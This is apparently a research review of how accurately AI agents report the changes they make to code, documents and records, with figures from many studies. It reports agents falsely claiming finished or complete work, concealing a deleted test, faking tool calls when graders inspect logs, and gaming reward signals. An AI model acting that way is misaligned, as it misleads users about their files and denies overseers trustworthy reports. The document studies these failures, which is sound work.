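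Both results support keeping a diff available, since people evidently like to compare old and new text. But neither study measured whether readers understood the changes correctly. A few highlighted passages are also much easier to read than a diff of a contract in which an agent has rewritten every sentence.

### The complaint about length

Programmers now read agents' descriptions every day, and many are tired of them. The descriptions usually accompany a *pull request*, a set of proposed code changes that a colleague reviews. Willison (2026), in *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;*, says today's agents write accurate and comprehensive descriptions, but still doesn't want to read them. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, finds them complete but so long that it takes a while to find out even what the pull request is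 about.

Other critics object to the content. Willison (2026) quoted the software engineer Kenton Varda, who had stopped a team from using AI-written change descriptions. Varda complained that they repeated details visible in the code but left out the broader explanation a reviewer needed. Lahtinen (2026), in *Please keep code descriptions simple*, asks programmers to explain why they changed something, not what they changed. Laravel's *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions* argues that a reviewer needs context from the person submitting the change, not an agent's summary of the diff.

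These reviewers can read code, so a description of what changed often repeats what they already see. The same description is more useful to someone who struggles to read a diff. The critics also want more reasons and less restating of changes, but the restated changes are the part that a diff can confirm.

Sometimes a change has no author to supply context. *Generating AI Descriptions of Automated Pull Requests* (2026) describes an automated process that used to attach a standard message to its pull requests. The process now passes the computed diff to a model and uses the model's summary instead. Even a summary that gives no reasons for the change is more informative than a standard message.

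Better layout might make long descriptions easier to read, but the evidence is weak. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Only OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists. Reviewers accepted 82.6 percent of its pull requests, and the median decision took 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. They accepted 43 percent of GitHub Copilot's, with a median decision time of 13 hours. Watanabe and colleagues caution that simpler changes or better code could explain the difference, and Codex did make smaller changes. A decision made in about a minute also leaves little time to read a description.

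Willison's remedy is to open with a short explanation that a person has written or approved, and to collapse the agent's full text under a heading with the model's name, where readers can expand it. But a person who asks an agent to update a budget usually has no colleague to approve the opening, so the model has to choose what goes there. If it opens with the new catering figure and leaves the loss of the insurance line in the collapsed text, the user may learn no more than they would from the agent's original message.

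## How often do written descriptions leave out or misstate changes?

Published error rates range from under 2 percent to 80 percent, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Some counted the changes a description missed, while others counted only false statements, so a description that correctly mentioned one change out of ten could pass. Most of the measurements come from program code and may not hold for a budget or a contract.

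### With the full list of changes in hand

The most direct measurement on ordinary prose is dated, since it tested GPT-4, a model from 2023. Ruan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the complete list of edits to each of 42 papers, so it didn't have to find or remember the edits to summarize them. The researchers then linked each sentence of its summaries to the edits it described. Annotators who had summarized the same papers did the same with their own sentences.

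| | Human writers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that the summary covered | 98.82% | 79.09% |
| Sentences that accurately referred to real edits | 100% | 95.96% |
| Sentences specific enough to link to particular edits | 95.56% | 89.82% |

For an average paper, GPT-4 left out about seven of the 33 edits, while the human writers left out fewer than one. False statements were less common than omissions. About one GPT-4 sentence in 25 did not match a real edit, or roughly two sentences for every three summaries.

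The omissions are the more important result because every missing edit was in GPT-4's input, so giving a model a complete computed diff does not guarantee a complete description. The shorter length of GPT-4's summaries explains little of this, since they averaged 309 words and the human ones 346.

The 79 percent figure may make the omissions look worse than they were, though. A vague sentence such as "there are grammar corrections" is hard to link to particular edits, so an edit that a summary hinted at could still count as missing. A corrected comma also counts as much as a changed result. A writer may reasonably skip the comma to keep a summary coherent, and it isn't clear how many of the seven missing edits a reader would have wanted.

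Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, also gave models a computed diff, this time of code. They trained three small models to write commit messages, ran each on 268 code changes and judged the results by hand. They counted a message as a hallucination if, for example, it contradicted the code change or itself, or merely copied its input. Hallucination rates were 14.2 percent for Qwen2.5, 19.5 percent for CCT5 and 21.6 percent for Llama 3.1, which the researchers summarize as about 20 percent.

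Most of the hallucinated messages contradicted the code. One described a fix for version 3 of a protocol, but the change added support for versions below 3. A reader could easily miss the error because the message includes the right feature and number.

Liu and colleagues also tested review comments, in which a model has to point out a problem with a code change. They found hallucinations in 42.8 to 47.0 percent of the comments, which they summarize as about 50 percent. Finding a problem is harder than describing a change, so this figure is a poor guide to how often descriptions contain hallucinations.

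The 20 percent for commit messages is uncertain too. Depending on the model, the judges couldn't assess 5.6 to 16.4 percent of the messages without knowing more about the project, and some of those may also be wrong. The categories didn't cover omissions, so an accurate message that left out half of the changes could be rated "informative". But the models were small, and Liu and colleagues excluded commercial ones because of the cost. Today's leading models are far more capable and probably contradict the code much less often.

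### Comparing two versions

A model without a diff must find the differences before it can describe them. Greisinger, Zhao and Eger (2026) measured how well this works for scientific figures in *EdiTikZ*. To train a figure-editing model, they collected pairs of similar figures drawn in TikZ, a language that describes a drawing in code. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, the images and code for each pair and had it write instructions for turning one figure into the other. Such an instruction is in effect a description of what changed.

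Two annotators checked 125 pairs. Half of the instructions contained at least one error:

- 34 percent omitted a change.
- 33 percent misinterpreted something, such as a number, a color or a position.
- 10 percent contained a hallucination, which is close to a phantom change.

These add up to more than half because one instruction can have several kinds of error. The annotators rated 82.9 percent of the instructions good or very good, so at least a third of all the instructions must have contained an error and still been rated that highly. This suggests that many of the errors were small.

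The model did much worse when it had only the images and not the code. In a repeat of the check on 90 cases, the share of instructions with an error rose from 50 to 80 percent, omissions rose by 16 percentage points, and wrong numbers rose from 1 to 8.5 percent. Someone who wants a model to compare two versions of a budget would probably get better results by giving it the spreadsheet files instead of two screenshots.

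The number of changes also affects these rates. The instructions in the full dataset contained 4.2 edits on average. If each edit had an independent 15 percent chance of being described wrongly, about half of the descriptions with that many edits would contain an error. With 33 edits, as in the papers that GPT-4 summarized, almost every description would. A rate per description therefore means little without the number of changes, and it can't be compared with a rate per change.

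### Pull requests by coding agents

Gong and colleagues report a much lower error rate for agents' pull requests. They analyzed 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and flagged 406 of them, or 1.7 percent, as highly inconsistent with the code. They used a program to score each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the type of task.

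| Agent | Descriptions flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Claude Code had only two flagged descriptions, so its acceptance rate of 50 percent means one pull request out of two.

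The score is a rough test, because a description could mention the right kinds of file and run to a suitable length but still get every detail wrong. To check the score, two of the researchers read 600 descriptions. It had flagged only 54.8 percent of those they judged clearly misaligned. Of the descriptions it flagged, 74.2 percent were misaligned.

Adjusting the 1.7 percent for both figures gives about 2.4 percent, but the true rate could be higher. The published percentages fit a sample with 42 clearly misaligned descriptions, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19. Those 19 would be 3.3 percent of the unflagged descriptions in the sample. If the same share of unflagged descriptions were misaligned across all 23,247 pull requests, about 4.6 percent of the pull requests would have clearly misaligned descriptions. Neither estimate is exact, because Gong and colleagues chose the 600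 to cover different agents, tasks and scores instead of drawing a simple random sample.

Even these estimates exclude descriptions that were only partly wrong, because the researchers counted partial matches as aligned. The agent's message about the event budget, which mentioned two changes and omitted two, might well have counted as aligned.

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type of error, by hand. Phantom changes made up 45.4 percent, descriptions that understated the scope of the work 22.0 percent, and placeholder or incomplete text 18.8 percent. The mix varied a lot by agent. Phantom changes were 74.0 percent of Copilot's cases, whereas understated scope was the most common error for Cursor, at 52.8 percent.

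Some of the phantom changes may appear because the agent wrote the description before doing the work. An agent may open a pull request describing what it plans to do, then fail or stop. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs, the label "WIP" (work in progress) and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A description of work that was never done is still misleading, but in these cases the agent wasn't misreporting a finished job. This kind of error should be rarer in messages that agents write after they finish.

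Developers accepted 28.3 percent of the flagged pull requests and 80.0 percent of the others, but much of that gap comes from Copilot. It produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and developers accepted hardly any of those. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62 and 82 percent. Flagged pull requests still did worse after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But a bad description may accompany bad or unfinished code, so it's hard to tell how often the description itself put reviewers off.

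### Why a high similarity score doesn't mean a complete description

Other studies of pull requests measure how similar a description is to the code change. They use an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. A program then compares the two lists and calculates a score, and a score near 1 means the texts are very similar.

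Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, used an embedding model called CodeBERT to compare descriptions with diffs for accepted pull requests, 24,014 by agents and 5,081 by people. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. A score of 0.94 doesn't mean that a description is 94 percent accurate. The lowest score for any description was 0.63, so a fairly high score is no evidence that a description is good.

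Similarity mostly reflects what a text is about. The budget message and the budget diff both cover catering costs and a total, so they remain similar even if the diff also shows a deleted insurance line that the message doesn't mention. A false sentence can score well too, because "Insurance is still in the budget" and "Insurance is no longer in the budget" use nearly the same words.

Ogenrwot and Businge also measured the overlap in wording between descriptions and code. It averaged 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A good plain-language description should use different words from the code, so low overlap isn't evidence of errors either.

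Gong and colleagues tested an embedding model against their hand-labeled sample, and it did badly. The model flagged 60 percent of all the pull requests as inconsistent, but only 8.3 percent of the descriptions it flagged in the sample were clearly misaligned. It also missed about a fifth of the clearly misaligned descriptions.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents scored slightly higher than people on single commits (median 0.72 versus 0.68) and slightly lower on whole pull requests (0.86 versus 0.88). But the pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, not the diff, so it doesn't drop when an agent leaves a change out of both the description and the commit messages.

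For single commits, Pham and Ghaleb had another model write a message from the diff and compared that message with the agent's. This takes the diff into account, but the comparison misses any change that the other model omits. They acknowledge that such measures may not fully capture whether a description is factually correct.

### Agents' reports on their own work

Checking each claim against a record of the work takes longer than computing a similarity score, but it finds far more errors. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents this way, each from a different real session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24 percent). Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim and 100 had two or more. Their published results for an automatic detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 individual claims, or roughly one in five, were false or unsupported.

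This is much higher than the 1.7 percent for pull requests, partly because the count isn't limited to claims about changes. In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, 69.3 percent overstated the success of the task. For example, a user wanted a page to have a dropdown list instead of a text box. The agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still had text boxes. A diff would have shown the agent's edits, but the user would still have had to work out what was missing.

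Other claims in that set plainly misstated changes. One agent added four to-do files to a folder of six but reported that the number had gone from 6 to 14, which is a misdescription. Another reported updating seven places in a program but had updated only six, which is a phantom change. Counting the files or reading the diff would expose these errors.

Agents' claims about what they checked may be even less reliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and report the scope of their review. They tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and kept each collection small enough for every model to read in full.

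In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Its final response was misleading in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs: it claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent and didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had read one distinctive line of it.

Two of the five tasks used text documents instead of code. The agent had to plan work from a software team's task list in one and check mathematical proofs in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, so all 40 of its runs were on these documents. It left something unread in every run and gave a misleading account in 34. These errors concern reading files, not changing them, but they are a reason to doubt a message like the budget agent's, which claimed that it had "checked the other lines".

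Errors that nobody notices are the hardest to count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions, and Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the cases in which an agent acted against a developer's wishes. But a case counted only if the developer visibly objected. The 339 claims that Yang and colleagues sorted have a similar limitation, because each came from a conversation in which a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the problem. Neither dataset would include a case in which the user never found out that the insurance line was gone.

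Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs instead of relying on complaints. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. They counted reading a file as an action, so these figures don't measure how often reports omitted changes.

### Records, documents and spreadsheets

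*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent edits bookings, orders and accounts in a database. In one example, an airline agent told the customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this. Advani calls this a *false success*. The results below include the share of all runs, calculated from the published figures.

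| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The rate of false reports depends heavily on which runs are counted. When airline agents failed at their task, they falsely reported success nearly half the time, but a customer who didn't know whether the task had failed would have received a false report of success about one time in ten. The agents used models from late 2025 and early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the rate among failed runs ranged from 13 to 79 percent depending on the model.

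These figures are the closest we have to a rate of phantom changes in records, but they don't measure it exactly. A program labeled a run as a false success if the task had failed and the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed". It did not compare each claim with the database. An agent that canceled a booking against the airline's rules could therefore fail the task, report the cancellation truthfully, and still be labeled a false success if its last message used such a phrase. When Advani checked 100 of these labels by hand, 92 were correct. The labels also don't cover omissions, so failing to mention an extra change would not in itself make a run a false success.

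No one seems to have published how often current models' descriptions leave out or misstate changes to documents or spreadsheets. The GPT-4 figures cover documents, but that model is old, and the 2026 figures from Greisinger and colleagues cover drawings. Sabouri and colleagues built an Excel add-in that describes each of the agent's steps in plain language and highlights the affected cells, but they used it to study how eight people worked with an agent, not to measure how often the descriptions were right.

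A lack of suitable data makes it harder to study omissions outside programming. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their study there and considered two public collections of recorded computer use. One stored each step as a type of action and a position on the screen, without the agent's words. They did not process the other in time. To measure omissions in spreadsheets, researchers would need the agent's closing message and copies of the file from before and after the work.

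## Why do models misreport their own changes?

An agent can leave a change out of its report because it has no information that the change happened. If it loses the insurance line while rewriting the whole budget, its record includes the new file, but finding the loss requires comparing that file with the old one.

### Changes the agent didn't intend

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much models damage documents while editing them. Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version of it. The paper's test, DELEGATE-52, avoids this by using pairs of edits that cancel out. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session must then merge those files back in date order without seeing the original ledger. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference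 in content is damage.

A program compares the two ledgers by breaking each into parts and scoring their similarity, with 100 for a perfect match. Each kind of document has its own scoring rules. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but converting the amount to different units doesn't.

The researchers built 310 tests from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They ran 19 models through ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits). The table shows the three best models and one older model. The last column is the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

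| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The best three models lost 25 percent on average, and the average across all 19 was 50 percent. Most of the damage came in sudden large losses, with nearly perfect round trips in between. So a user could check a few edits, find them fine, and still have a badly damaged document. The weaker models mostly deleted content. The best ones mostly kept it but got it wrong, and a wrong figure in the printing line is harder to spot than a missing line.

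Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Scores also varied by type of document. On Python programs, 17 of the 19 models lost essentially nothing, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did that well in only 11 of the 52 fields. Most research on agents' reports concerns program code, so it may understate how many unintended changes an agent would have to report in a contract or a budget.

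Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse than without them. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Tools ought to help when an agent uses them to replace a single cell without rewriting the others, but even GPT 5.4, which ran code more often than the other three, edited documents slightly more often by writing out files than by running code. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

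These results overstate the risk of a small everyday edit. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and noted that commercial systems can reduce such damage with checks and specialized tools. Splitting and merging a whole ledger is also much harder than changing one figure. Newer models seem to have no published scores, but they probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months.

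DELEGATE-52 also measures only damage. Laban and colleagues didn't ask the models to describe their edits, so we don't know how often a model would have noticed the damage and reported it.

### When the report follows the plan

An agent's report can also reflect what it planned to do rather than what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' stated plans, their logged actions and their later reports. They sorted every step into one of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing or running a command, and used the longest common subsequence to test whether a report was closer to the plan or to the log.

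Suppose an agent plans to read the budget, edit it and run a check. It reads the budget and edits it twice but never runs the check. It then reports that it read, edited and checked the budget. All three reported steps appear in the plan in the same order, but only two appear in the log. The report therefore scores 1 against the plan and 0.67 against the log, a difference of 0.33.

Across 2,327 sessions, agents' reports weren't generally closer to their plans than to the logs of their actions. But the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The method is coarse, since it counts editing the wrong file as writing, just like editing the right one. A language model also extracted the plans from the agents' messages, and a manual check found that 33 of 171 extracted steps weren't in those messages.

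An agent can also repeat another agent's mistake. Some agents give parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, and rely on their reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a subagent drops the insurance line without reporting it, the main agent may also leave the change out of its report to the user.

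Smyth and colleagues also ran their file-review tests on six models, with subagents either required or forbidden. Subagents helped the models cover more of the files. But when models using subagents still left a file unread, they failed to disclose it in 83 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model.

### Noticing what is gone

A model that compares the two versions directly doesn't depend on any agent's memory, but it has to notice what is missing. *AbsenceBench* gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The table shows F1 scores, with the best results in the first two rows. The last two rows show one model without extra reasoning time, first on the ordinary test and then with the words "missing line" marking each gap.

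| Model | Average | Pull requests | Number sequences | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extra reasoning | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| The same, with gaps marked | 83.3 | 64.9 | 97.7 | 87.4 |

No model scored above 40.0 when asked to find lines missing from a list of code changes in a pull request. This task is similar to checking whether a description has left out a change.

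Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that a model can recite several missing lines in a row once it has found the gap, but that scattered single omissions keep interrupting it. If so, a single insurance line missing from a long budget would be one of the harder cases.

Three of the models also looked for added lines, and all scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests. These scores probably overstate how well they would spot an agent's mistakes, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and stood out among code changes. A line that an agent wrongly adds to a budget would usually look like the lines around it.

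*AbsenceBench* offers an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that *transformers* use to process text. Nearly all language models are transformers. For each word, the model compares a set of numbers called a query with a set called a key for each earlier word, and draws most heavily on the words whose keys match best. A deleted line has no words in the new version, so it has no keys there. The old version still contains the line, but nothing in the new version marks where it was.

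To test the attention hypothesis, the researchers marked the gaps to give the models something to attend to. Scores rose by an average of 35.7 percent across three models and two kinds of marker. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because showing where the gaps are would make the task easier for a person too. Difficulty attending to gaps also can't be an absolute barrier, since two models scored above 95 on number sequences. The researchers call their explanation an initial hypothesis.

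Marking the gaps isn't an option when the model's task is to find them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which applies the same hypothesis to omissions in clinical notes, observes that anyone able to place the markers would already know what was missing. A diff program can identify what was removed by comparing the two versions. Its entry for the insurance line reads "removed: Insurance, 310", which turns the absence into words that a model can attend to.

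*AbsenceBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published scores for current ones. The best evidence on a newer model comes from Greisinger and colleagues' study of drawings, in which a 2026 model omitted a change from about a third of its instructions. However, the task was different and the model was fairly small.

An agent with tools does not need to find the missing lines by reading. *AbsenceBench* notes that a simple program could solve its tasks, and today's agents can write and run one in seconds, but an agent has to choose to do so. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested could easily have opened every file, yet they left at least one unread in two thirds of the runs. So it is safer for the surrounding software to compute the diff every time the agent finishes.

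### What gets lost in a short summary

A model can leave things out even when it has a complete diff, as Ruan and colleagues found with GPT-4. A short summary can group changes or drop them. "Corrected the spelling of 30 words" groups 30 change records, while "Updated catering and the total" covers only two of the four changes in the budget. Grouping is usually better, but it can hide an exception. If an agent replaces a supplier's old name in forty places, one of them may be the title of a signed contract that should have kept the old name. "Updated the supplier's name throughout" is true and covers all forty changes, but it wouldn't lead anyone to the mistake.

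Models may be more likely to omit changes that seem unrelated to the user's request. If someone asks for a new catering figure, a model that reports only the relevant changes will mention the new figure and the new total but leave out the changes to insurance and printing, which the user had no reason to expect. This is a plausible explanation for some omissions, but confirming it would require a study of which changes models leave out.

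Users also can't tell from a report's level of detail whether something went wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only an agent's report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. The model recovered roughly a fifth of the agent's log. Much of the rest was probably routine, such as opening files. The result was about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work.

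Sometimes an agent records a relevant fact in its notes but leaves it out of its report. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted it. In its notes, the agent mentioned the removed test and added that most of the core functionality was intact. It then wrote a summary that listed the tests as converted, with a check mark, and didn't mention the deletion in that list. The agent may have left out the deletion just to keep the summary short, but including it would also have made the work look unfinished.

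### Rewards for looking finished

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes behavior that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

Suppose an agent has checked three of the five lines in a budget. If the grader sees only the final message, "I checked every line" may score higher than "I checked three lines and ran out of time". Training would then favor the false report. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the misleading reports in their tests. It is an example of *specification gaming*, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure of success without achieving the intended goal.

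Their other suggestion is that the training tasks may have been easy enough that the agent always finished them before reporting that it had. Even if no grader was fooled, training would then never have distinguished "finish the job and report it" from "report that the job is finished". The difference would appear only when a user sets a longer or more tedious task. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Neither explanation assumes that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

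How common such reports are depends on how serious they must be to be counted. Zhang used a language model to look for agents overselling their work in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. In 1.8 percent of sessions, the overselling was severe, meaning that it was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences. Yang and colleagues sampled reports from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. The higher figure also matters to a user who relies on a report to learn what changed, because a small false claim can hide a lost line. The rate of severe overselling also varies by setting, and was only 0.1 percent in coding sessions at Transluce, which published Zhang's study.

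Developers have started to measure misreporting themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's safety assessments of its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems found in coding work.

In tests by Smyth and colleagues, all 12 models gave misleading reports in most of the reviews they left incomplete. The share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for the smallest GPT-5.6 model. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models weren't significantly more likely to admit that a review was incomplete. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file.

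The researchers made the file collections large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to a five-line budget. But the difference fits both of their explanations, because a larger task takes more work to do but no more effort to report as done.

There is some direct evidence that training causes models to misreport their changes. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the false claims of o3, one of its 2025 models, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing its evaluators without an equal gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in which the grader was a model. Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicts what a software tool will return, learned to add assurances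 of success to its predictions, and its scores rose without any improvement in accuracy.

Persuasive writing doesn't always fool graders, though. Yang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. A report that mixes real work with one false claim is presumably much harder to catch.

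To reduce false claims like o3's, OpenAI gave models impossible tasks in training and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet Smyth and colleagues found that they still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. The training may have had some effect, because no one knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

Another remedy is to let the grader see the agent's log as well as its final message. That makes a false claim easier to catch, but it may also give the agent a reason to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents expected a grader to inspect their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A diff is safer from tampering if a separate program saves the before state and computes the comparison where the agent can't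 alter either.

The newest models may misreport their changes less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating on a task isn't the same as misreporting it, but if both come from training that rewards apparent success, reducing cheating may also reduce misreporting.

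Smyth and colleagues say they didn't test whether training causes the false claims they counted. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, let the grader see the log for only one of them, and compare how accurately each copy reports its work.

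## Can another model catch the errors in a description?

A second model can review a description for errors before the user reads it. For the event budget, the reviewer would check the agent's message against both versions of the table for anything false or missing. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. A simple judge costs at most a few cents per text, but the evidence so far suggests that it finds false statements far more often than omissions.

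### Errors planted in medical notes

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where software called an AI scribe drafts a doctor's note from a consultation. Like a description of changes, the note summarizes a longer record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tests how well a language model that has the transcript can find errors in these notes.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes from acted, simulated and invented consultations. One note in each pair was complete, as far as they could establish, and the other was the same note with one planted error. The main results use 495 pairs. In 293 of them, the flawed note left out a fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202, it contained an added or altered fact.

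The researchers tested eight judge designs, combining three choices. The judge could look only for statements that the transcript didn't support, or also for anything important that was missing. It could answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10. The researchers could use a single answer or combine eight.

The eight designs ranked the flawed note below its twin 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission. A tie counted as half a success, so guessing would score 50 percent.

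Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in everyday use, where a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. On single notes, the designs that looked for missing facts and gave a yes-or-no answer flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the complete notes. Few people would keep reading warnings with so many false alarms.

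*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports a similar result for medical chatbots' answers. Clinicians using an AI judge would have had to read over 90 percent of all the answers to catch 90 percent of the incomplete ones. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6 percent of the time.

People may not share this weakness. The study of medical notes cites an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But they were reviewing draft messages to patients, which is a different task.

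### The same weakness outside medicine

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance when models reviewed answer keys. In one test, the key had to list all the words, out of 15, that fitted a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The researchers planted errors by adding a wrong word or removing a correct one. Models found the wrong words six to seven times as often as the missing ones.

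Some of those detections were luck, since models also flagged errors in keys that had none. After subtracting the false-alarm rate, Chen and colleagues found that detection on the word lists was 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones. The 9-point result could be due to chance.

A reviewer can check the entries on the page for errors, but to find a missing entry it has to work out what the list should contain, the same task the writer failed at. Models are worse at this than at judging single entries. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged one word at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all the right words.

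Most of these models answered without extra reasoning time. With it, GPT-5.1's score for listing the words rose from 0.67 to 0.98. The score is for writing a list rather than reviewing one, but the gain is a reason to expect that current models, which usually reason before they answer, would also review lists better.

### Better prompts and more votes

One remedy is to tell the judge to look for omissions. The medical researchers already used a judge in their own product, and its prompt included a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 percent of the flawed notes, but with that instruction the judge also flagged 12.1 percent of the complete ones.

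Combining eight answers instead of using one helped a little. The researchers also tried a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. For one judge, its best new prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the consultations used to choose prompts, but 2.3 points lower on new ones.

Extra reasoning helped more, raising the share of omission pairs that one judge ranked correctly from 57 to 67 percent. The judge also got better at spotting false statements, so the gap remained. The choice of model also matters. When asked for a score, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged about 20 percent of the notes with an omission and only 2 percent of the complete ones. But it still ranked only 68 percent of pairs correctly for omissions, compared with 96 percent for added or altered facts.

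These results fit the explanation in *AbsenceBench* that a model can't attend to missing text. A new prompt can make the judge more likely to report errors, but it doesn't specify what to look for.

### Listing the facts first

The researchers got better results when they had the judge look for specific facts instead of asking it whether anything was missing. First, a model without access to the note lists the facts that the transcript establishes. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades those by importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and a program flags the note if a critical one is missing.

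A single prompt can do much the same. One of the automatically written prompts already included an instruction to list the facts and check each one, but the judge had too little room to do so without extra reasoning. In the last row of the table, a note counts as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, yes or no, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
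| Open question, score, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
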